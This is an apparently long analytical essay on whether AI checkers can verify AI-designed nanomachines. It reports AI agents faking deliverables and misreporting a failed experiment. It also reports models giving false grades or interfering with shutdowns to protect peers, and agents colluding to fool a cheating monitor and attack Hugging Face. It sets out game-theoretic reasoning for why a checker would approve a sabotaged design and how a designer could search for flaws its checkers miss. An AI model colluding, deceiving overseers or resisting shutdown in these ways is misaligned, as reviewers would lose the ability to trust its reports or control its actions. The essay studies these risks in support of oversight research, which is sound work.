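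AI judges can also be too lenient when they grade practical work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when AI judges replaced human ones, GPT-5.5's score was almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though the AI judges still ranked the models in the right order. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was flawed. To discover this, a judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. A checker that read only an AI's summary of a molecular machine could miss flaws in the design in the same way.

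AI checkers can also misread their own tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that set up a chemical simulation badly could likewise report a danger that doesn't exist or miss a real one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, none met its standard for employees.

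Models are also poor judges of their own work. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that leading models rate their own text above text by other models or people. If reviewers asked such a model to choose between a human engineer's simple design and its own more elaborate one, its preference would be weak evidence of which is better.

*Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* measures a related effect in judgments of whether code is correct. A model had a 99 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen faulty one when the code came from elsewhere, but only an 89 per cent chance when it had just written the code itself. Testing the checker only on a fixed collection of programs would not have revealed this drop. The bias was smaller when one model judged another, which is a good reason not to let the designer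 check itself.

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* notes that a model judges an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the two. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the second is likely to approve the first one's mistakes even if it has no bias toward its own work.

### Five checkers and one blind spot

Suppose a checker catches each flaw with probability 0.9. If five such checkers miss flaws independently, all five miss a given flaw with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If the five are copies that miss exactly the same flaws, one flaw in ten still gets through, the same as with a single checker.

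Real checkers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose each checker catches 90 per cent of flaws, but 1 per cent of flaws are of a kind that no checker recognises, and the checkers' other misses are independent. Two checkers would let through about 1.8 per cent of flaws, three about 1.1 per cent and five almost exactly 1 per cent, which is about a thousand times what five would let through if all their misses were independent. Adding more checkers would barely help, because none of them would recognise the remaining flaws.

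People could look for blind spots by planting flaws in harmless designs and counting how many get past all five checkers. But by the rule of three, they would have to plant 300,000 flaws and see every one caught to be confident that fewer than one in 100,000 gets through. If they planted 300 and all were caught, they could be confident only that fewer than about one in 100 gets through. The test also covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

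Using checkers with different training and methods would help. Models from different companies may still have learned from much the same textbooks and papers. If five systems calculate reaction barriers by the same method, and that method wrongly gives 1.7 eV for a particular bond, all five will accept the figure. A better set might include one checker that simulates the device by a different method, one that relies only on laboratory measurements, and one that looks for proofs. Human chemists would also be worth including, since their mistakes are probably less like an AI's.

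All these rates are averages over some collection of flaws, but a saboteur can deliberately choose a flaw that the checkers are likely to miss. If the designer can predict how the checkers will respond, perhaps by running copies of them, it can privately try 100,000 different ways to hide a harmful function. Even if the checkers' misses are independent, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that all five would approve. Reviewers could make this harder by limiting how many designs the AI may submit and by using checkers it has never had access to. An honest designer wouldn't search for ways to fool the checkers, so five varied checkers would be a very good defence against its errors.

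### When a flaw needs an experiment

In the software example, the debate ended when the judge looked up a version number. A debate about a molecular machine could end with a question whose answer nobody can look up, such as how fast a certain surface reacts with blood plasma.

Debate would still be useful if it reduced a huge argument to one measurement. Chemists who couldn't follow the design could still make the measurement, and the debaters' eloquence wouldn't affect the result. But if each of the 190 runs in the earlier calculation ended in a week-long experiment, a single laboratory would need more than three and a half years to do them all.

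Many of the experiments would also turn up nothing. In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) reports that OpenAI made 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed, and 35 attached to their targets. That rate is useful in protein design, where one good binder may be enough. If a checker's warnings about dangerous reactions were right as often, people would run about nine experiments for every real flaw they found. Nobody has measured how often such warnings would be right.

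People would therefore need a rule for warnings that they can't confirm in time. If a flaw counted only once an experiment had demonstrated it, a device that slowly damaged patients' organs would be approved. If any unanswered warning blocked a design, a single overcautious checker could block every design. Prover–estimator debate suggests a compromise, in which the designer has to supply enough separate evidence that the design is probably safe even if some of that evidence turns out to be wrong. Some experiments would be reckless to run, such as releasing a device into the open air to test a warning that it could copy itself there.

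Checkers could also search for ways to misuse a design, and might have noticed that Wentworth's fusion generator could become a bomb. But a convincing demonstration would be close to a set of instructions for building the bomb. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the more general point that a debate can reach the correct verdict without any control over what else its transcript conveys. Reviewers could keep such transcripts secret, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the verdict was sound.

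## Would the checking systems side with the designer?

An AI checker that finds a harmful function in a fabricator's design might not report it. If the checker has goals of its own, it may expect to advance them by letting the design through. Collusion means that the designer and its checkers cooperate to get a harmful design accepted. Collusion would defeat even a checker that never misses a flaw, because people learn of the flaw only if the checker reports it.

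### The bargain in "AGI Ruin"

The best-known version of this objection is in points 34 and 35 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", which appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In his example, one AI designs a nanosystem and secretly wants staples, while another checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, because half the universe would be useful for almost any purpose.

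Even if the designer is dishonest, this bargain can only happen if the harmful function gets past the other safeguards, such as tests and proofs. The checker then has to find the function and realise that the designer is offering something in return for silence. It also needs a goal that extends well beyond its task, since a system that cared only about answering chemistry questions correctly would have no use for half the universe. And it has to believe that the designer will keep its side of the bargain. The designer no longer needs the checker once the nanomachines are at work, so the checker would have little reason to trust an ordinary promise.

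Yudkowsky answers that the checker could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. If the designer were a ten-line program with one line that split the proceeds with whoever approved its design, a checker that read the program would know it was going to share them. Real AI systems consist of billions of numbers that no human can read this way, which is why Yudkowsky thinks people could not take part in such bargains. People could refuse to show the checker the designer's code, but he expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to cooperate even if they can only estimate each other's code. Nobody has shown that an AI can do this with another AI as complicated as itself, so this is the most speculative part of the argument.

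He also gives a simpler version that doesn't depend on trusting the designer. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the nanosystem, and the checker can see from the code that the new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Nobody knows how much space such code would need. Drexler's estimate for molecular computers implies a storage density of around three megabytes per cubic micron. If the code took a terabyte, it would fill a cube about 70 microns wide, roughly the width of a hair. That is far too big for an artificial blood cell but easy to overlook in a desktop fabricator. The hardware to run the code would take up more room, and an honest checker that found the code or the hardware would have something definite to report.

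### When approving pays better than reporting

Suppose two checkers review a sabotaged design, and either of them can stop it by reporting the flaw. The world's resources are worth 99 points to whoever controls them. If both checkers approve, they and the designer get 33 points each. A checker that reports the flaw goes on working for people, which is worth 5 points to it. If only one checker approves, people shut it down and it gets nothing. The first checker's points are then:

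| | Second checker approves | Second checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker approves** | 33 | 0 |
| **First checker reports** | 5 | 5 |

The first checker's best choice depends on how likely the second is to approve. If that probability is c, approving is worth 33c points on average, which is more than 5 when c is above about 15 per cent.

More checkers make the bargain riskier. With ten, each of the eleven parties would get 9 points, but a checker that approved would get them only if the other nine approved too. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 94 per cent likely to approve before approving is worth the risk. But if the ten are copies that reason alike, each can expect the others to do whatever it does, so it approves, because that gets it 9 points and rejecting gets it 5.

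The least certain number is the 5 points for reporting. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might value even an eleventh of the universe vastly more than anything people could offer it. If reporting is worth only a thousandth of a point, the 94 per cent falls to about 36 per cent.

People could respond with decoys. For every design the AI has sabotaged, they might submit nine with a harmful function they had planted themselves, and shut down any checker that approves a decoy. Even if the other checker is sure to approve, a checker that can't tell the difference then has only a one in ten chance of collecting its 33 points. Approving is worth 3.3 points on average, so it does better to report. But a superintelligent designer might mark its own work in a way that people couldn't imitate.

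A checker that wants only paperclips and a designer that wants only staples would both gain by getting past the humans, even if they expect to fight each other afterwards. Each would like the whole universe, but neither has anything against the other's product. Each therefore rates its own victory at 1, and rates the other's victory at 0, the same as the shutdown of both. A coin toss to decide which of them wins is worth 0.5 on average to each, which is better than being shut down. In a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, each would rate the other's victory at −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0 on average, no better than a shutdown.

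To make the game zero-sum, people would need a checker whose goal was to minimize the number of staples. Yudkowsky accepts that AIs with exactly opposite goals might expose each other, but he thinks nobody can set an AI's goals that precisely. A developer can reward a checker for every flaw it finds, as in debate, but "AGI Ruin" argues that training an AI on an exact target doesn't ensure that it will pursue that target in new circumstances.

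### Drexler's conditions

Drexler thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust, provided they arrange the systems so that collusion is a losing strategy. He traces the idea to around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he reprints his list of the conditions that matter:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
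|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| The plan works even if some refuse to join | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes only through limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
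| They all know these circumstances | They lack knowledge of their situation |

A review of a fabricator could use twenty checkers from different developers, some for surface chemistry and others for control software. People would start a fresh copy of each checker for one question and give it only the part of the design it needed. Each copy would have no memory of earlier reviews and no contact with the other checkers. It would also have no clock, making it harder to coordinate the timing of any plan. A single report backed by evidence would be enough to stop the design.

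Drexler argues that much of this is good engineering anyway, because several competing designers produce better proposals than one, and varied critics find more mistakes. He accepts that copies of one model may support each other's deceptions, and would sometimes treat their answers as coming from a single source. Auditors could also save a checker's state, run it again with some detail changed, and see whether its answers stay consistent. A checker would find it hard to keep up a lie through hundreds of such trials, especially if the auditor was also highly intelligent.

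Limiting communication may be the hardest condition to meet in a nanotechnology review, because every checker must see at least part of the design. A fabricator with millions of parts has plenty of room for a hidden message, just as a chair made of trillions of blocks has room for a password. People could use their own software to rewrite the plans in a standard form, which would remove many hidden messages. But rewriting the plans would not remove a harmful function, and in Yudkowsky's simpler version that function itself contains the offer.

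Keeping the checkers ignorant also has limits, because a superintelligent system might work out that others like it exist. Drexler replies that it would also work out that different systems exist, including some meant to catch it, and would conclude that collusion was risky. In the example with ten checkers, this would lower each one's estimate of how likely the others are to approve. Yudkowsky would expect systems that can predict one another so well to conclude instead that they can all safely approve.

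### The argument between them

When Drexler posted the argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can arrange matters so that they don't. They might find a strategy you missed. Drexler answered that this didn't engage with his proposal. The claim that superintelligent systems always collude covers every arrangement of them, so a single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute it. He thought dismissing such a promising approach required something close to a theorem.

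Yudkowsky didn't expect a proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences must include one that would betray the rest. He said the harder question was which AIs people could produce with current training methods before it was too late.

Drexler is right that a general suspicion that clever systems will find a way to collude is a poor reason not to research the idea. Much of his list can be tested experimentally. But people deciding whether to build a particular fabricator need evidence about the checkers they have, and knowing that some other set wouldn't collude would not help them much. One participant made a similar point about copies of the same model. He thought they were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to stop them. Drexler agreed that people had to weigh such considerations when choosing between approaches.

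The two men also disagreed about what a superintelligence is. Drexler thinks intelligence is a property of a system, like the ability to predict, and that it is a mistake to imagine it as a creature with plans. He proposes dividing the work as a large organisation does. Some AI systems would compete to propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the results. No part of this arrangement would need a long-term goal of its own. He pointed to language models, which contain a great deal of knowledge although their basic training only teaches them to predict text.

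Since then, AI companies have built agents that work towards a goal for days, so the market has not moved as far from creature-like systems as Drexler hoped. People could still use a more limited system for checking. A model that receives one question about one chemical reaction and then stops has much less opportunity to pursue a plan than an agent that manages a whole review. It could still have hidden goals, however, and might recognise the question as its one chance to act on them.

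Yudkowsky could believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked how people could use them to prevent a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems without broad, long-term aims could still be excellent at bounded tasks such as engineering design, planning and looking for weaknesses. He said people could use them to build strong physical defences before any hostile AI could attack. One reader found this plausible but doubted that anyone would develop such systems before less careful researchers built a single, more general AI.

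Yudkowsky would rather use one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology than a group of AIs that spy on one another, because the spies would have to become good at deception. This is a serious drawback of Drexler's approach. A checker has to understand sabotage to find it, and that knowledge would also help the checker take part in it.

A weak checker might still help with ordinary products, such as those of a fibre factory. It is less clear that it could find a flaw hidden by a superintelligent designer, and early measurements of how well weaker overseers supervise stronger systems are discouraging.

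David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He finds Drexler convincing about large groups of systems, provided people design the arrangement carefully. But he agrees with Yudkowsky about two AIs without such constraints, as in debate, where he thinks collusion approaches certainty as they become more capable. The payoff example also suggests that collusion is easier between two AIs, because a checker with only one partner needs much less confidence to collude.

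Dalrymple would also give AIs jobs in which collusion achieves little. Some search programs rely on guesses for speed but not for correctness. In the proof that no shorter route through the Swedish towns existed, for example, a good guess about where to look next could save months. Two AIs that supplied such guesses could conspire to slow the search, but they couldn't make it accept a false result. A proof about a nanotechnology design would still depend on the description of chemistry that people had given the program, so people would also have to keep the AIs from writing that description.

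### How current models treat one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that AI models sometimes cover for each other without any bargain. It tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tests, one model had to grade another's work, which deserved to fail, and a failing grade meant the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the grader to protect the other model, but all eight models did so at least some of the time, by giving false grades, interfering with the shutdown or in other ways. They did it more often for models that had cooperated with them before, and the highest rate was 99 per cent.

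*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models in which the general pattern held, although one model's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the failing AI with a human employee who would lose their job, which made no significant difference across the four models they tested. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests the models were probably not showing loyalty to other AIs in particular, but a grader that passes bad work out of something like kindness is still unreliable for safety inspections.

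This matters for a proposal in the 2022 LessWrong thread to destroy any AI that supplied a sufficiently dangerous design. The threat might discourage the designer, but it could also give the checkers a reason to hide what they found. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) raises the same concern about companies that use AI agents to manage other agents. People could avoid telling the checkers what would happen to the designer, though a capable checker might guess.

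Models also accept opportunities to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which four advanced OpenAI and Claude models could choose to accept secret tools for colluding. When nothing suggested they were being watched, all four accepted every neutrally worded offer. Accepting a tool in a simulated competition is very different from approving a weapon, but the result suggests that a checker may accept an offer to collude without being told to.

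Warning the models that someone is watching may not do much to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly in simulated markets. In one case, an agent colluded considerably more after being told that people would monitor its thoughts, but its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before. Reviewers who relied on a checker's written reasoning could miss this kind of change.

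A checker can be too lenient without siding with the designer, like the models that overrated code they had just written. The same study, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), also tested models on code that followed malicious instructions planted in a file. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work. Simply telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect. This leniency is much easier to prevent than a secret bargain, because people can start every review in a new conversation.

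### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating against people's wishes happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing agents on security problems, some of which were accidentally impossible. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They worked together to fool the program they believed would check their work for cheating, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others.

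The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them did. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about six in a million. So either agents like these very rarely report one another, or their decisions were far from independent.

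Drexler expects large numbers to make collusion harder. This case is weaker evidence against him than it first appears, because most of his other conditions favoured the agents. They could talk freely for days, and the plan didn't need everyone to join. They were also very similar. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, while a second accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Also, nobody had appointed these agents as checkers. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Giving every checker a clear duty to report and a direct line to a person would be a simple improvement.

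The incident gives more reason to worry about isolation. Restricting AI systems to limited channels, as Drexler proposes, works only if people close all the others, and these agents found one, in software they shared, that OpenAI had overlooked.

The investigation itself depended on an AI checker. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only a few days at OpenAI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their view that doing the work by hand would have been "completely infeasible". They didn't notice the model lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, they were concerned that reading about so much cooperation might have made the model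 more likely to think of colluding.

They did notice a different problem. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the AI analysts were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, and that Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, called the analysts "very credulous". A designer might not need to offer checkers like these anything in return for their approval, because a convincing explanation of the harmful part could be enough. Reviewers could give the checkers only the plans, without the designer's explanations, but this would also make an honest designer's plans harder to check.

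## Could the AI be asked for something easier to check?

A complete fabricator design has millions of places where a saboteur could hide something. Reviewers could avoid much of the searching by asking the AI for less than a finished design, though the result would usually be less useful.

### Ranking what people have proposed

One proposal in the 2022 LessWrong thread would have the AI only pick the best of a thousand ideas from human researchers. If the ideas were steelmaking processes, it would reply with a number from 1 to 1,000, and perhaps two more giving the steel's strength and density. The screen would display nothing else, so the AI couldn't add a persuasive message. If the steel turned out weak, people would at least have learned something about the AI.

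Choosing one of 1,000 options conveys log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. That is too little to hold the 64-bit password from the example of the sabotaged chair. A full design conveys far more. Drexler's assembler arm has 4 million atoms, and if the designer chose each one from four elements, those choices alone would convey 8 million bits.

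The AI could still pick the worst option on the list. If one human proposal in a million has a catastrophic flaw that nobody has noticed, a list of a thousand has about a one in a thousand chance of containing such a proposal, and the AI can't add one. People could lower the risk further by asking for the ten best options and choosing one at random. Even if the AI put the dangerous proposal in its top ten, they would pick it only one time in ten.

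Jessica Taylor worked out the general version of this idea, called quantilization. MIRI describes a quantilizer that chooses at random from the best 1 per cent of a set of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. Its expected harm is at most 100 times that of choosing at random from the whole set, however badly it judges what is best. Taylor also showed that quantilizers perform poorly when used repeatedly. A thousand lists of a thousand proposals would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one proposal with the catastrophic flaw, and a saboteur could give good advice until a flawed proposal appeared. Choosing at random from the top ten on each list would cut the overall chance of disaster to about 10 per cent, which is still far too high.

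*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that some message would persuade people to release it. The paper proposes letting the AI choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. But safe answers can combine into a dangerous message, and seven rankings would be enough to convey a 64-bit password. The paper therefore proposes rewarding the AI only for its current answer, and settling whether that answer was right before asking for the next.

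They also suggest a way to judge answers that are hard to score. To test whether an AI is good at picking research projects, people could fund its choice and another chosen at random, then reward the AI for how much better its choice did. A laboratory could do the same with a thousand proposed tools for mechanosynthesis.

If the AI ranked a thousand proposals and each took a week to test, a good ranking could save the laboratory about 19 years. But if none of the proposals works, the top-ranked one will fail too. For the Princeton radio chips, ranking a thousand layouts drawn by human engineers would find the best conventional one but miss the strange ones that outperformed it. People could instead build up a layout through a series of rankings. But each layout has 324 tiles and takes 324 bits to specify, and each choice among a thousand options supplies about 10 bits, so after 33 rankings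 the AI would have had as much influence as if it had drawn the whole layout.

Armstrong and O'Rourke have another scheme for questions with measurable answers, such as how fast a surface reacts with blood plasma. Usually, after the AI answers, people switch it off without rewarding it and then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the measurement and rewards the AI for accuracy. Because the AI is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This works only if the AI cares about nothing except that reward, and somebody has to make the measurement when the answer goes unread.

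### Design tools instead of designs

In the comments on "AGI Ruin", one participant challenged others to name a decisive use of AI that only an AI could work out but people could reliably check. Another proposed that the AI write a single program, a fast and accurate simulator of how atoms move and bond. Human engineers would design the nanomachines, using headsets and gloves to see and handle the simulated atoms. They could try a part, watch it fail and change it much faster than they could in a laboratory. The commenter thought people could design very complex nanomachines if they could see what they were doing.

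Unlike a finished machine, a simulator makes predictions that people can test one at a time. The commenter suggested several checks:

- compare its results for small groups of atoms with those of slower programs that people already trust;
- have a separate program search for cases where the two disagree;
- demand proofs that it conserves energy, momentum and electric charge, and that its errors stay within stated limits;
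- make every simulation take the same time, because a saboteur could otherwise steer engineers away from good designs by making them slow to test.

The simulator's code might also attack the computer it runs on, so the commenter wanted extreme computer security. The other danger is that false physics in the simulator could lead the engineers to build a trap without knowing it. This would be hard for the AI to arrange because it wouldn't know in advance what they were going to design. One reply said the main advantage of the idea is that the AI could no longer place each atom itself.

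However, a simulator can only be checked this way on small groups of atoms. The running time of the most trusted method for calculating the energies of molecules grows roughly as the seventh power of their size, so if ten atoms took an hour, a hundred would take more than a thousand years. A rigged simulator could be accurate for every group small enough to check and wrong about one larger arrangement, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

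People could partly prevent this by requiring the simulator to add up contributions from small neighbourhoods of atoms, as many existing programs do. They could then use the slow method to recheck only the neighbourhoods that occur in their design. A stiff machine made of repeated parts would have relatively few distinct neighbourhoods. But electrical forces reach beyond a small neighbourhood and would need separate checks. The comparison would also have to be very precise, since an error of 0.1 eV in a reaction's energy barrier changes its rate about fiftyfold.

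The commenter admitted that the plan rests on a large unproven assumption, that an AI could be strong enough to write the simulator but too weak to manipulate or hack people through it. The commenter found this plausible but had no short argument for it. When someone asked why a narrow AI couldn't write the simulator instead, the commenter knew of no reason and thought a narrow AI would be vastly preferable, because it would be less risky and need much less checking.

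Good checks also don't give the AI a reason to help. As the commenter pointed out, it could say it lacked the computing power, whether or not that was true.

Another participant noted that such tools help only with problems people could eventually have solved themselves. If engineers can't tell which of their designs are safe, producing designs faster doesn't help. The tools could also speed up less careful groups. An accurate simulator would be as useful for designing a poison as an insulin pump, so asking the AI for tools reduces the risk of sabotage but may increase the risk of misuse.

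### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

Yudkowsky prefers a single AI that accepts correction over several AIs that spy on one another. It would think only about nanotechnology and one use for it. An alarm connected to its internal workings would go off if it began to think about its programmers, the design of AI systems or minds of any kind.

Yudkowsky would stop the whole line of research after an alarm. Removing the offending thought and carrying on would be a mistake, because some later thought would escape detection. If the alarm caught 90 per cent of such thoughts and people continued after each one, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one of the first twenty. He expects the plan to fail even with the alarm.

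Kumar and Garrabrant, two alignment researchers, argue that an AI's work would be easier to check if the AI did not model people. They compare an AI that models people to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The better the student gets at passing exams this way, the less anyone can tell from a high mark what the student knows.

Suppose half of an AI's designs are safe, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the safe ones and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. An approved design is then about 95 per cent likely to be safe. If the AI knew the reviewers well enough to get 90 per cent of its unsafe designs approved too, an approved design would be only 50 per cent likely to be safe, the same as an unreviewed one.

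Keeping the AI ignorant would be difficult. Most of what people know about nanotechnology is in papers people wrote, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it. Reviewers would also teach the AI's developers, if not the AI, which designs pass. Each time the reviewers rejected a design and the developers adjusted the system, the process would become slightly more likely to produce designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than it would be if the AI itself aimed for approval.

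An AI that doesn't understand people also can't work out what they meant to ask for, so its users would have to write much more exact specifications. Kumar and Garrabrant give atomically precise manufacturing as an example of a task that an AI might solve without modelling people. They add that giving people access to such a system wouldn't obviously lead to a good future, since it would work equally well for anyone.

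The alarm may be the weakest part of the plan, because people would have to recognise when a system they don't understand is thinking about minds. Its written reasoning might look as innocent as the colluding agent's did in the simulated markets.

### Drexler's small specialists

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed a way to obtain a system with limited knowledge from one that knows too much. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something. Developers would ask a capable AI to rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible, provided the new version could still be taught a wide range of subjects.

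Drexler expects this to remove most factual knowledge, because facts take up space and a good learner can acquire them later. Infants, for example, learn languages without being born knowing any words. The small system also couldn't guess the missing vocabulary, because mathematics and logic don't determine the words of English or Klingon.

The developers would then teach each copy of this learner one speciality and record everything they taught it. Afterwards, they could shrink each specialist again and remove its ability to learn. They would also start it from the same saved state for every task, so it couldn't accumulate information about the world from one task to the next.

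An appendix applies this to engineering. One system discusses the user's needs in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal description of the physical task. Separate specialist systems propose designs, simulate them and score them, while a curator system stores the good ones in a catalogue. The specialist systems never interact with the user and don't need to process human language. A fabricator project could use the same arrangement, with people inspecting the formal description before it went to any specialist system.

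A program's size is easy to check because people can measure it without understanding the program. A one-megabyte learning program can hold about as much text as two novels, so it can't contain a detailed account of human psychology. But a small program can still be harmful, because an instruction to put a timer in every blood cell might take up only a few dozen bytes.

Drexler considered whether an AI might hide its plans inside structures the learner needs. He answered that distillation could replace those structures with new, compact ones, so nobody would have to understand the old ones. This relies on the AI doing the distilling being honest, since a dishonest one could put the same plans into the new version. Drexler therefore wanted developers to begin before their AI became dangerous, or to go back to a saved version from before then and proceed more carefully.

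Drexler acknowledged other limits. It can be extremely hard to judge what a brilliant specialist AI could infer from the facts it has. A request for artificial blood cells, for example, would reveal a good deal about human bodies. People could also combine safe specialists into a dangerous system. Drexler saw no sharp boundary between circuit design and strategic planning, since both involve working out how to reach a goal.

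Nate Soares, the co-author of Yudkowsky's book, has objected to dividing AI into specialised services. He expects that either the separate systems will be too weak to matter, or one will be general enough to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. Drexler replied that this confused his services model with his argument about collusion, which doesn't depend on limiting the systems' intelligence. That defends the argument about collusion, but Soares's objection still applies to the 2015 proposal, because a specialist that could invent a complete fabricator might be general enough to bring back the control problem.

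### What narrow models can already design

Narrow scientific models already do valuable design work, which is evidence against the first half of Soares's objection. SoylentNews (2025) describes an improved version of RFdiffusion2, an enzyme-design program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The improved version solved all 41 problems in a set of difficult design problems, while the previous version solved 16. One of its developers said designed enzymes had always been about ten times worse than natural ones, but the new ones were in the same range. The team described the program's output as "blueprints for physical nanomachines".

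The research organisation Biohub (2026) announced that its model ESMFold2 had designed proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days, and the proteins worked in the laboratory. ESMFold2 builds on a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. These sequences contain nothing about how human reviewers think.

General AI models are catching up with specialised protein models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its protein tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Claude models outperformed specialised ones at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

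The general models are still far behind specialised ones at predicting a protein's complete structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 and ESMFold2 scored 0.93, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). OpenAI also used specialised models to choose the sequences and select the candidates for its 322 laboratory tests.

The main drawback of narrow models is that they are less convenient. OpenAI points out that each one accepts only certain kinds of input, that combining them takes expertise, and that new requirements may mean changing the software or retraining the model. A general model accepts a new requirement in plain English. This convenience may be why the industry has moved towards general systems. A participant in the forum discussion *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* argues that these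 systems' lack of modularity counts against Drexler's predictions, but agrees that GPT-4 was still a service and not an agent with long-term plans.

Specialised systems have also done well in materials science. 24 Chasa's *Китайски олекотен AI агент позволява на изкуствения интелект не само да мисли* reports that MatBrain, a Chinese system made of two small models, was 66 per cent more accurate overall than large models including GPT-5, and that its hardware costs were 95 per cent lower. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the gap may have narrowed.

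Knowing what to make is often easier than knowing how to make it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asked seven general-purpose AI models to search for new insulating materials for computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked stable in calculations, and the best model averaged four per run. But only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible route for making it.

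Researchers at MIT trained a narrow model, DiffSyn, to propose temperatures, times and ingredients for making materials. According to Technology Networks' *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials*, it learned from more than 23,000 recipes published over 50 years. The team followed its suggestions to make a new zeolite, a porous material used in industrial chemistry, with improved resistance to heat. A chemist can read DiffSyn's recipes and try them on a small sample.

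None of these systems has designed anything like a fabricator, and they all learned from large datasets of a kind that doesn't exist for mechanosynthesis. But they could already help with much of what people want from nanotechnology in the near future, such as better drugs, catalysts and filters, without anyone having to trust a superintelligent AI. One drawback is that a model trained only on proteins can't detect that a customer wants a toxin, so the people who run it have to refuse such requests.

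## Would the checks be finished before someone built the design?

Many of the checks described so far would take years. A finished design would have to sit unused all that time, and somebody might decide not to wait.

### Reasons to build early

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly agreed that the industry was moving too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump made slowing down difficult. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to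 curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondering what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side under those restrictions.

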